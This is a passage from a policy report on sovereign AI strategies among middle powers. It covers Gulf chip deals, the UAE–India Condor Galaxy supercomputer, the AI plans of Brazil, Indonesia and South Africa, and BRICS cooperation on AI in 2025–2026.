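War has become a second obstacle. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

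Six people familiar with the plans for the campus told Reuters that the UAE was revising them. The later phases will probably be spread across several sites around the country, and officials are considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, rooms inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and the first phase seems to be continuing with extra protection. Spreading out the campus may also help with electricity, since the full project could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

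Hosting chips on home soil prevents a foreign company from switching them off, but it doesn't protect them from missiles. The involvement of the American partners who supplied the chips also helped make the buildings a target. Few discussions of sovereign AI before 2026 took these risks seriously.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia struck a similar deal, though it has achieved less with its own models. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns its AI company, Humain, which launched in May 2025, just before Trump's visit to Riyadh. Humain first ordered 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and later announced large data-centre projects with the chipmaker AMD and Elon Musk's xAI. The November 2025 authorisation capped Humain at 35,000 GB300s, the same limit as G42, with similar security and reporting conditions. The kingdom also promised to invest $600 billion in the United States.

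Humain's main model is ALLaM, an Arabic system that Saudi Arabia's national data authority developed before Humain existed. Most of the versions the authority described in 2024 were adapted from Llama 2. In August 2025 Humain launched a chat app built on a newer version with 34 billion parameters. Saudi Arabia has bought on a similar scale to the UAE, but it started later, and its laboratories have published less than TII or MBZUAI.

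Qatar has spent more on shares than on its own models. Its sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and that December it set up an AI company, Qai, with a $20 billion infrastructure venture alongside the Canadian investor Brookfield. Qatar also has a modest Arabic project called Fanar, which in 2024 included a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained in Qatar and a 9-billion-parameter model adapted from Google's Gemma 2. The Anthropic stake would gain value if the company did well, but it did not protect Qatar in June 2026, when Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department regardless of who its shareholders were.

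### A supercomputer for India

The UAE has also started to sell computing to other middle powers, and India is its first big customer. The two countries signed a memorandum in 2024, and in January 2026 their leaders announced that the UAE would help to build a supercomputer in India. In February, G42, MBZUAI and India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a public research body, agreed on a term sheet at the New Delhi summit, with Cerebras supplying the machines. The two sides formally exchanged the document in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, with both leaders present.

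G42 and India describe that document differently. G42 announced that it had "formalized the framework and the commercial terms". India's official summary, narendramodi.in's *List of Outcomes* (2026), calls it a term sheet to "pave the way for collaboration". A term sheet normally sets out the main points of a contract that the parties still have to write. In February, Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy 8 exaflop AI supercomputer in India* noted that nobody had announced a timetable, and G42's May release gave neither a date nor a site.

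The machine, Condor Galaxy India, will consist of 64 Cerebras CS-3 systems. Each is built around a single chip the size of a dinner plate, whereas other manufacturers link many small chips. Together they should reach 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10^18 operations a second. Scientific supercomputers are ranked on much more precise arithmetic than AI needs, so Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to build supercomputer for India* (2026) is too generous in describing the machine as competitive with the world's leading supercomputers. For the same reason, its 8,000 petaflops can't be compared directly with the 68 petaflops that Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) gives for India's 40 public supercomputers.

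A comparison with AI chips is fairer. Dividing by the peak speed of an H100 gives

8 × 10^18 ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 8,100

On paper the machine equals about 8,100 H100s, though probably fewer in practice, since Cerebras's peak figure assumes favourable conditions. In a year it could supply about 71 million chip-hours, nearly eight times what the IndiaAI Mission had granted by July 2026. That would matter a great deal to Indian universities and startups. But the machine has only about 3 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings at Abu Dhabi. One training run at California's threshold would occupy all of it for about a year.

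*India, UAE partner on AI sovereignty to bypass Google, Microsoft* (Ghosh, 2026) presents the deal as another option for India, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed at least $45 billion. PMINDIA's *Visit of the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi* (2026) promises access for public and private users, including for commercial work. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Ghosh that G42 would struggle to match the software and support that American cloud companies sell with their chips.

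Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution thinks India chose Cerebras because its machines are fast at inference, which suits a country focused on applications. The machines can also pretrain models, as G42 and MBZUAI showed with Jais. But Cerebras launched its next generation in August, according to domain-b's *Cerebras launches CS-4 server system to accelerate AI chatbot queries* (2026), so India's machine may already be one generation old when it arrives.

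### Who could switch it off

India would control the building, the power supply and the rules on data. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner* (2026) states that all data will stay within Indian jurisdiction. That commitment seems to depend more on the deal than on Indian law, which, as Ghosh notes, lets companies send personal data to most countries, so the contract has to state it explicitly.

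G42 would control daily operation. Its unit Core42 will work with C-DAC, and G42 told Ghosh that one of its units would handle installation, operations and maintenance. G42 declined to disclose the price or confirm who will own the hardware, but it may own the hardware itself. It describes its "Intelligence Grid", which includes the Indian machine, as facilities that it builds, owns and operates for governments, and Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, writes that Emirati capital will fund the project. If G42 withdrew its staff in a dispute, C-DAC could keep the machine running only if its own engineers had learned how.

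Cerebras would provide technical support, and no other company makes compatible parts. Ghosh reports that G42 and MBZUAI accounted for 86 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, so Cerebras would have a strong reason to side with Abu Dhabi in a dispute with New Delhi.

The US government can put pressure on both Cerebras and G42. The Commerce Department could add India to its licence list or write to Cerebras privately, as it wrote to Anthropic. Existing machines would keep running for a while without spare parts and updates. Washington could also press G42, which needs American approval for its chips in the UAE. An Indian operator would be less vulnerable, because India is outside the licensing groups. By choosing G42 as the operator, India therefore takes on some of the UAE's exposure to American pressure.

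None of this makes a shutdown likely. Washington approves of the UAE as a partner, Cerebras wants foreign sales, and G42 is trying to win other governments as customers and would ruin its reputation by cutting off the first one. But India depends on one more foreign party than it would if it bought the 64 systems and had C-DAC run them. In that case it would depend only on Cerebras and Washington.

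### What partners have received

So far the finished products are models. Nanda 87B, the Hindi and English model from December 2025, is free to download. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE’s G42 To Deploy 8 Exaflops Of AI Compute In India* reports that it is adapted from Llama 3.1, so it reflects Meta's choices as well as G42's. Sarvam now offers a larger Indian alternative. For partners with few laboratories, the published K2 training data and code may be more useful than any finished model.

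The promised computing has not arrived, and G42's record is a reason to be somewhat cautious about schedules. The American part of its Condor Galaxy network had reached 20 exaflops by May 2026, compared with the 36 originally planned, according to Middle East AI News' *G42, India finalise commercial framework for Condor Galaxy*. More systems are due, including one in France.

Money has gone mostly to sectors other than AI. None of the $5 billion of Emirati investment announced during Modi's visit is for AI. It consists of $3 billion for RBL Bank, $1 billion for the lender Sammaan Capital and up to $1 billion for infrastructure that the two sides will "explore".

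Middle East Briefing's *UAE Commits US$5 Billion to India* argues that the supercomputer puts India inside the Emirati hardware stack. But the hardware is American, and the UAE contributes capital and operating experience. Joshi sees such arrangements as a third way between self-sufficiency and dependence on one superpower. This is partly right. India would rely less on Nvidia and the three big American clouds, so a dispute with any of them would do less damage, but its exposure to the US government would stay about the same.

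Yadav advises middle powers to judge a supplier by how easily they can leave it. By that test, India could still improve the deal, since the parties have published no final contract. It could ask for ownership to pass to C-DAC after a few years, for Indian engineers to run the machine alongside G42's from the start, and for spare parts to be kept in India. Without those terms, the machine, with computing power equivalent to 8,100 H100s, is better suited to research and startups than to any service that must stay online.

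## What have Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa chosen?

None of the three countries has a state laboratory like Abu Dhabi's TII or a deal with Washington for chips. Their developers mostly adapt foreign open-weight models, while public bodies and companies rent foreign cloud services for daily work. Brazil has the largest plan, but its main machines will not run before late 2027. Two private companies lead in Indonesia. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after journalists found invented sources in it.

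### Brazil: the plan and its money

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) dates from July 2024 and runs to 2028. It totals R$23 billion (about $4.4 billion), three and a half times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, but more than half is lending. In slides from August 2025, the science ministry (MCTI) listed R$12.72 billion of credit from public lenders and other sources, R$5.57 billion of grants from the national science fund (FNDCT), and R$2.9 billion from the federal budget. Companies and state enterprises supply most of the rest. The ministry marked the federal budget money as a projection that each year's budget still has to confirm. Grants and federal spending together come to about $1.6 billion, not much more than India's programme.

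It is hard to tell how much of this Brazil has spent. Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation for the Senate's science committee, found no published table of the sums authorised and spent each year, and no public way to connect spending with results. The ministry runs a dashboard, and according to MCTI's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025), 25 of the plan's 54 actions had delivered results by November 2025 and 15 more had started. The participating agencies supply this information themselves. One of the listed results is a call for research proposals, so an action can count as delivering results before any research has happened.

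The largest purchase under Brazil's plan came two years in. IIA-LNCC's *Final Version* (2025) summarises the plan's final text as calling for one supercomputer among the world's five most powerful. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower* describes the government's decision in August 2026 to buy one American and one Chinese machine instead, and to aim for a top-ten ranking.

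Ayres, reporting for Reuters, puts the package at R$2.3 billion ($444 million). Of this, R$1.3 billion is for computing infrastructure in Rio de Janeiro with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, a speech-recognition firm, mainly to develop large language models. The other R$1 billion is for a machine in Rio Grande do Norte, a north-eastern state with plenty of wind and solar power. Officials expect Nvidia to win the tender for it. The science fund will pay for both projects in stages. The agreement with the Chinese companies begins in July 2027, and the northern machine should start operating by the end of that year.

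The northern machine's target is 7,200 petaflops, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, the machine equals about 7,300 Nvidia H100s:

7.2 × 10^18 ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 7,300

The machine could then repeat the pretraining of South Korea's A.X K1 in about two weeks. Suppliers often quote speeds for less precise arithmetic, and in that case its equivalent size would be only a half or a quarter as large. Even at a quarter, it would be larger than the cluster SK Telecom used, and so big enough to pretrain a respectable national model.

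In its terms of reference, Brazil's national scientific computing laboratory, LNCC (2026), warns of technological dependence in a strategic field and asks the supplier for training, maintenance and technology transfer as well as hardware.

### Brazil: buying from both sides

Lula's government defends building one Chinese and one American AI supercomputer as a way to avoid depending on one company or country. But according to The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026), Brazil will need two sets of software and two sets of trained engineers, and it can't pool the machines for one large job. These drawbacks mainly affect training, because engineers can move a finished model's weights from one type of chip to the other with some conversion work.

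In August Brazil had not said whether American export rules applied to the Nvidia machine. Since 19 November they clearly have, and the supplier needs a licence because the buyer is Brazilian. If the US government refuses one, Brazil would still have the Chinese half of the plan. But that half could be a reason to refuse, because the licence rule is meant to keep chips from reaching China, and both Huawei and iFlytek are on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign companies that American firms need permission to supply. Brazil is asking for Nvidia chips while buying from Huawei, whereas the UAE was removing Huawei equipment when it got its Nvidia chips.

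The Chinese machine may also be exposed to American pressure. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, even outside the United States, could breach US export rules.

American companies are already much larger suppliers in Brazil than this package suggests. In September 2024 Microsoft alone promised to invest R$14.7 billion in cloud and AI over three years, more than six times the cost of both supercomputers. Public bodies use such services for sensitive work. Nogueira's *Why Brazil needs to train its own AIs from scratch* describes a São Paulo state court tool that drafts case summaries with OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud, and the federal audit court's assistant, ChatTCU, which also uses foreign models. A 2025 resolution from the body that oversees the courts allows language models to draft judicial documents. The June order against Anthropic did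 not affect these tools, but a broader order could.

Brazil's domestic cloud is still at an early stage. The plan set aside R$1 billion for it, and in April 2025 a planning table on gov.br listed the science fund's contribution as under review. MGI's *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica* (2026), an agreement the management ministry drew up in August 2026, commits the parties to develop a national cloud that runs in Brazil.

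### Brazil: models, the bill and the main constraint

Most of Brazil's models are adapted from existing ones. Maritaca AI, which makes the Sabiá family, specialises in further training open-weight models for Brazilian use. Gaia, which Google presented in June 2025, builds on Google's Gemma 3. The city government of Rio de Janeiro has released Rio-3.5-Open-397B, which AI-Radar's *The Rio-3.5-Open-397B Model* describes as a fine-tuned version of an Alibaba Qwen model. Its 397 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes when compressed, so the city needs at least three high-end graphics cards to load it. The state of Piauí is developing SoberanIA, a platform that IIA-LNCC calls entirely Portuguese-language, but it is unclear whether its model was pretrained in Brazil.

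Nogueira wants Brazil to go further. He estimates that the computing would cost roughly $1.5 million to $20 million to adapt an existing model into a competitive one, and $111 million to more than $1 billion to train a frontier model from scratch. His adaptation estimate is far above the few thousand dollars that Thailand's ThaiLLM run cost because he assumes larger models, far more text and expensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

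He argues that open-weight models are clearly worse than closed ones and that Chinese companies will eventually stop releasing the weights of their best models. The first claim is weaker now because Moonshot's K3 models came out after he wrote in 2026. The second looks stronger now that Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed.

Nogueira's proposal copies a South Korean competition. Twenty Brazilian teams would get R$4 million each for six months, then the best eight would get R$12 million each, and the last three R$30 million each. The total is R$266 million over 18 months, about a quarter of the R$1 billion that the national plan originally proposed for a Brazilian language model. At his exchange rate and chip prices, R$30 million would rent about 1.2 million hours on Nvidia's B200, which does about as much arithmetic as three million hours on an H100. A finalist could therefore afford one run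 slightly larger than A.X K1's, with nothing left for failed runs, data or salaries. The model would probably be mediocre. Nogueira wants Brazil to have people who have done pretraining, and he doesn't promise to match the leaders. Maritaca would compete for the money, and one of his criteria is recent publications in deep learning, where he has a strong record. Even so, the proposal costs little compared with the supercomputers and would show whether Brazil has teams that could use them well.

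Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, passed the Senate in December 2024. It grades AI systems by risk and puts duties on high-risk ones, including documentation, incident records and human intervention. According to the Senate evaluation, it would also help the state avoid depending too much on single suppliers. The bill then stalled in the lower house, whose president, Hugo Motta, was waiting for an agreement with the Senate in June 2026 (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI in campaigns.

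Brazil has struggled most with carrying out its plan. *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital* (Strickland and Borges, 2026) still described infrastructure as the obstacle in September 2026, more than two years after the plan began. The Senate evaluation gives some reasons. Brazil has strong university researchers but few AI specialists in the civil service, and no document specifies who is responsible for the plan's results. The evaluation also found that nobody had mapped where the new infrastructure would go or how the state would pay to run it. *Soberania Digital no Brasil*, a discussion paper from May 2026, covers Switzerland's open model, Uruguay's gradual approach and India's public digital infrastructure, and identifies what Brazil could adapt.

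### Indonesia: two companies take the lead

Indonesia has had a national AI strategy since 2020. In August 2025 its communications ministry published a draft roadmap for carrying it out, with a target of 100,000 newly trained AI specialists a year. The draft proposed a sovereign AI fund between 2027 and 2029, managed mainly by the state investment agency Danantara, but did not include a cost for the programme. At the end of 2025 the roadmap still needed a presidential regulation to give it legal force.

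Indonesia's national models came from the private sector. The telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and the ride-hailing and payments group GoTo launched Sahabat-AI in November 2024, with open-weight models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. The models are based on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. AI Singapore, a Singaporean government programme, continued pretraining those two on South-East Asian languages to make its SEA-LION models, which the Indonesian team then trained further on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

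The team trained the instruction-following version on about 448,000 question-and-answer pairs in Indonesian and just under 100,000 each in Javanese and Sundanese. Many developers could afford the computing for this modest amount of text. It is harder to find people to write and check good examples in languages that Meta and Google have little commercial reason to cover. In 2025 the partners added a 70-billion-parameter model, also based on Llama, and extended the project to Balinese and Batak.

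Singapore gave Indonesia a better starting point than the original American models, at no charge, and other countries can reuse it too. But this means that a project about Indonesian sovereignty depends on decisions in Singapore as well as California. Indosat's majority shareholder is also foreign, a joint venture between Qatar's Ooredoo and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong.

Indonesia uses both American and Chinese suppliers, and unlike Brazil it leaves most of the buying to companies. Microsoft promised to invest $1.7 billion in 2024 and opened a cloud region in 2025. Amazon has run one near Jakarta since 2021, and Alibaba has had data centres in the country since 2018. GoTo, which helped build a national model on American weights, agreed to move services onto Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds. In 2024 the government announced a $200 million AI centre by Indosat and Nvidia in the city of Surakarta.

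This openness has become riskier for chips. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 in all, for a Jakarta data centre whose intended customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Each chip counts for roughly 40,000 units of total processing performance, the measure in the American rules:

2,300 × 40,000 = 92 million

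That is nearly eight times the threshold of 12 million that the November 2026 rule sets for data centres with Chinese customers. A new deal of this kind would need a licence, and the operator of the existing data centre may need one too if it still serves INF Tech. The rule exempts American-owned data centres, which also puts Indosat, a maker of Indonesia's national model, at a disadvantage against Microsoft and Amazon.

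Indonesia's government has some power over the companies that serve its large market. In January 2026 it temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, over sexualised fake images, and later restored access under conditions. Indonesia can use this power to influence how a foreign model behaves there, but it doesn't give the country a model to replace it.

So far, a lack of public money has held Indonesia back most. Indosat and GoTo adapted models because they had customers for them, and neither has an obvious commercial reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on pretraining. A shortage of skills among developers and intended users has been almost as limiting. The chip licence could become a worse problem if the sovereign fund starts to buy hardware.

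### South Africa: a policy with invented sources

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. Two weeks later the news site News24 reported that several academic journals in the draft's reference list did not exist. Experts believed a language model had made them up.

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the list contained fictitious sources and withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the fictitious sources were more than a technical issue because they had compromised the document's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) dates the cabinet's decision to 5 June. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the notice in the Government Gazette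 was dated 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

Malatsi said in September that a new draft would be ready by March (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). But at the end of October an official said the public would see the text only after the cabinet approved it for comment, which would not happen before March 2027 (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). The second consultation will therefore begin at least ten months after the first one collapsed. The World Bank also left South Africa off its 2026 map of economies with a national AI strategy, an embarrassing side effect (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*).

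The missing policy has not stopped anyone from building models. Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg start-up, released InkubaLM in 2024. It is a true home-trained model, but it is tiny, with 0.4 billion parameters and 2.4 billion tokens of training text in five African languages, English and French. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, one pass through that text takes

6 × (4 × 10^8) × (2.4 × 10^9) ≈ 5.8 × 10^18 operations

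or about four hours on a single H100. Computing was clearly not what kept InkubaLM small. Only two of its African languages, isiZulu and isiXhosa, are official languages of South Africa, which has twelve, including sign language. Text in the others is even scarcer.

Universities collect much of the language data. Researchers at the University of Pretoria, for example, turned the government newspaper *Vuk'uzenzele*, which appears in all the official written languages, into a public dataset. Volunteers across the continent share data and tests through the Masakhane network. South Africa could use far more of this work at little cost.

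South Africa has little public computing power for AI. Its main academic supercomputer, Lengau, has run in Cape Town since 2016 and consists mostly of ordinary processors, which are slow at AI work. The grant for the University of Cape Town's shared AI facility would roughly cover the cost of renting chips for one pretraining run like A.X K1's. The largest plan comes from a private company, Cassava Technologies, which has Zimbabwean roots and a London headquarters. In 2025 it said it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. If each chip is as fast as an Nvidia H100, a customer who rented them all could repeat A.X K1's run in about a month.

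Foreign clouds are much more established. Microsoft opened South African data centres in 2019, Amazon in 2020 and Google in 2024, and Huawei also has a cloud region in Johannesburg. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to invest a further R5.4 billion and R30 billion respectively (a rand is worth about a third of a Brazilian real). South Africa's data can therefore stay in the country, but American companies run most of the machines that hold it. Relations between the two countries are bad enough that the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. South Africa does not currently need an American licence to buy advanced chips, and it would be sensible to buy some while that lasts.

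South African developers are short of money and training text, but the state's lack of expertise has hurt the national effort most. The ministry in charge of AI policy failed to catch a well-known kind of language model error in its own document, which set it back about a year. Buying access to a better model would not fix that lack of expertise.

### What separates them from India and the UAE

The table lists the main models. All are open-weight except Sabiá-4, which Maritaca sells as a service, and possibly SoberanIA.

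| Model | Country | Developer | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 | Brazil | Maritaca AI | Adapted |
| Gaia | Brazil | Google and Brazilian partners | Adapted from Google's Gemma 3 |
| Rio-3.5-Open-397B | Brazil | City of Rio de Janeiro | Adapted from Alibaba's Qwen |
| SoberanIA | Brazil | State of Piauí | Unclear |
| Sahabat-AI | Indonesia | Indosat and GoTo | Adapted from Llama and Gemma, partly through Singapore's SEA-LION |
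| InkubaLM | South Africa | Lelapa AI | Home-trained |

Wealth explains part of the difference from the UAE, which could pay for a state laboratory and offer Washington large investments. It doesn't explain the gap between Brazil and India, since Brazil is much richer per person and its plan contains more public money. India approved its programme only four months earlier, yet by mid-2025 it had thousands of subsidised chips in place and had chosen its first model developers.

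India moved faster mainly because it subsidised rented chips, which private cloud companies already had or could order. The UAE also began with rented machines, in Amazon's cloud. Brazil chose to own its supercomputers, which required a tender and a site and meant waiting until late 2027. Owning them will give Brazil more control, but its developers have had little public help with computing in the meantime. Nogueira's competition would be much closer to the Indian model, and Brazil could start it without waiting for either machine.

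The November rule's exception for American-owned data centres makes renting chips even easier, but less sovereign. A Brazilian subsidy for chip rental would now go mostly to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, unless the government reserved part of it for local operators and helped them through the licensing process.

Some developers deliberately chose to adapt existing models. A city government has no reason to pretrain a 397-billion-parameter model when Alibaba offers one for free, and Indosat and GoTo needed a working Javanese assistant more than a new base model. At the national level, adaptation looks more like the option that remained. Brazil's plan proposed R$1 billion for a national language model, but two years later the country's best-known developer was still asking for a quarter of that to begin. Indonesia's draft roadmap postponed its fund until 2027 at the earliest, and South Africa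 had no approved policy for weighing the options.

Adapting existing models is still probably the right choice for all three countries, because the large multilingual models already cover Portuguese well and most Indonesian and South African languages have too little text for pretraining. But a government that adapts models by default tends to neglect what makes adaptation work, such as local datasets, tests in its own languages and a plan for when a base model's developer stops publishing its models. Brazil will have a real choice between adapting and pretraining in late 2027 if the Nvidia machine gets its licence or the Huawei one arrives on time.

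## What has cooperation through BRICS delivered?

Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa each lack something another country could supply, such as chips, money or people who know how to train models. All three belong to BRICS, a diplomatic group of large emerging economies. India, the UAE and China are also members, and Chinese companies build the best open-weight models. In principle, the members are well placed to share resources. Since 2025 they have agreed on a lot of text about AI, but most of the concrete offers have come from China, and India has been slow to accept them.

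Brazil, Russia, India and China held their first summit in 2009, and South Africa joined soon afterwards. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE joined in 2024, and Indonesia in 2025. The usual count of eleven members includes Saudi Arabia, which received an invitation in 2023 but has been slow to confirm that it accepted. The 2025 summit declaration (BRICS, 2025) also lists ten partner countries, including Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria and Thailand.

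BRICS has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or common budget. The chair passes to a different member each year, and leaders adopt declarations by consensus, so one government can block any sentence. It does have a well-funded bank, the New Development Bank, which the first five members opened in Shanghai in 2015.

### The Rio statement

At the July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on governing non-military uses of AI. D'Auria reports on the Brazilian chair's website that three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed it.

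The leaders call for cooperation to help countries obtain AI technology and "critical components", which presumably means chips, and to remove barriers to finance. They want developing countries to have fair and secure access to good datasets, including multilingual ones. They encourage open-source development and, more specifically, "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", the kind Indonesia and South Africa could afford to run. They put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and support two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. They also affirm every country's right to write its own AI rules and build up its own technology.

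Each of the practical requests leaves governments a way to opt out. Open-source development should be "in line with national policies and priorities", and access to data is subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. The leaders also want protection against unauthorised use of copyrighted work and fair payment for its owners, which is reasonable but conflicts somewhat with their wish for easy access to data. For example, a South African team with very little isiZulu text to train on would have to pay for the books and newspapers that make up much of it.

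The statement includes no sums of money or deadlines and makes no agency responsible for anything, which probably explains why members found it so easy to reaffirm. Foreign ministers did so in September 2025 (BRICS, 2025). When they met in New Delhi in May 2026, they could not agree on a joint statement because of the war involving Iran, so India issued a chair's statement instead (*Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting*, 2026). Yet NDTV (2026) reports that the same meeting committed members to implementing the AI statement. Since the AI statement is mostly principles, it is hard to tell what implementing it would involve or how anyone would notice if a member failed to do so.

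### India's year as chair

On 12 September, the first day of their New Delhi summit, BRICS leaders adopted a declaration that welcomed more than 400 meetings held in 30 Indian cities during India's year as chair (BRICS, 2026). AI appears throughout the declaration, and Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) covers the passages one by one. The leaders again ask for better access to AI resources and for work on risks, and they recommit to the Rio statement. Their warning about cultures poorly represented in datasets is almost word for word the one from Rio.

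The declaration's more specific passages concern particular industries. Members' patent offices are to cooperate on AI, and energy officials noted a plan for a digital centre of excellence on smart grids. In finance, members already run annual cyber exercises and a channel for warning each other about security incidents. AI models have become good at finding security flaws, so this cooperation may be the most useful item in the declaration for a bank in Johannesburg or São Paulo, although it doesn't give anyone access to a better model.

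India's contribution was mostly in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which companies and ministries can build services. The declaration welcomed work on a BRICS repository for such systems and on pilot projects, according to IANS's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026). India has signed agreements on such infrastructure with 24 countries. It shares designs and each government runs its own system, which avoids most of the arguments about dependence that surround AI models.

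India had made its bigger diplomatic effort on AI outside BRICS. 86 countries, including the United States and China, supported the declaration from its February AI summit. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), that declaration also contained no concrete commitments, though it mentioned voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity.

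### What members can use

The table separates the items that exist from those still at the stage of a proposal.

| Item | Who runs or proposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance statement | All members | Adopted July 2025, no budget |
| Financial cyber drills and warning channel | Members' financial authorities | Running |
| China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center | China | Launched in 2024 |
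| Repository for digital public infrastructure | India, as chair | Work under way in 2026 |
| Smart-grid centre of excellence | Members' energy officials | Planned |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Founding agreement signed July 2026, open to non-members of BRICS |
| Open-source AI community | China | Proposed September 2026 |

The New Development Bank is the obvious source of money for chips or data centres, and the Rio statement mentions development banks as a way to close gaps in infrastructure. The bank has lent mainly for transport, energy, water and similar projects. In early 2026 it agreed to lend about $320 million for a public "smart hospital" in São Paulo that will use AI in emergency care. That loan pays for using AI, but it equals about 70% of what Brazil will spend on its two supercomputers, so a single loan of this size for computing infrastructure could change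 what a middle power is able to build.

The cooperation centre is harder to assess. Xi Jinping told the 2024 summit in Kazan that China had launched it, and *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), an article from Chinese state television, shows its logo at an event in Shanghai in May 2025. This is weak evidence that the centre has carried out research or training.

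### China's offers in New Delhi

On the Saturday of the September summit, Xi invited BRICS members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the organization's founding agreement on 16 July, including Brazil, Indonesia and Russia but no member of the European Union. The invitation implies that some BRICS members had not signed. *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that on the same day Xi proposed a BRICS initiative on using AI in industry.

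On Sunday Xi presented five more proposals: an open-source AI community, a partnership of special economic zones, a cloud platform for digital industry and skills, help with building smart factories, and an alliance to train engineers and recognise each other's qualifications (Raj, 2026, *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*). The AI community would include cooperation on large language models and specialised training courses.

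Stan concludes that the pitch failed to win over the other leaders, because the joint declaration left it out. But the leaders adopted the declaration on Saturday, and Xi did not propose the open-source community until Sunday, so that omission is weak evidence. The missing endorsement of the Shanghai organisation is better evidence, since Xi raised that on the day of the declaration, but leaders seldom reopen a negotiated text for a speech. The declaration does acknowledge China's annual AI conference in Shanghai and congratulate India on its own summit, a fairly clear sign that the drafters carefully balanced the two countries.

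Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) reported that India had not yet responded to China's open-source AI offer. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) noted that India had used its February summit to propose a path between Washington and Beijing. China will soon have a better opportunity to promote its offer. It will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the next summit, according to Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), so it will write the first drafts.

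### Why cooperation stays shallow

The most serious obstacle is conflict between members. India and China fought a deadly border clash in 2020, after which India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. India is therefore unlikely to build its public services on a Chinese-led platform. The conflict between Iran and the UAE is worse, since Iran has fired missiles and drones at the UAE this year. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reports that leaders reached agreement only after negotiating over the two countries' differences. According to the Chinese text, BRICS's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), they agreed by reaffirming their "respective national positions" on the region.

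American chip rules are a second obstacle, and they directly affect shared computing. The UAE got its Nvidia chips partly by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies also covers those that serve Russian or Iranian ones. A BRICS computing centre open to companies from all members would quickly exceed the rule's threshold and then need Washington's permission to buy more chips. Switching to Huawei's chips would not remove the legal risk.

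The leaders do object to this kind of pressure. The declaration condemns unilateral sanctions and lists a wider digital divide among their effects. *BRICS Summit 2026* (Dash, 2026) reports that Modi also warned at the summit of the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals". Xi attended, and the warning could apply to China, which restricts minerals, as well as to the United States, which restricts chips.

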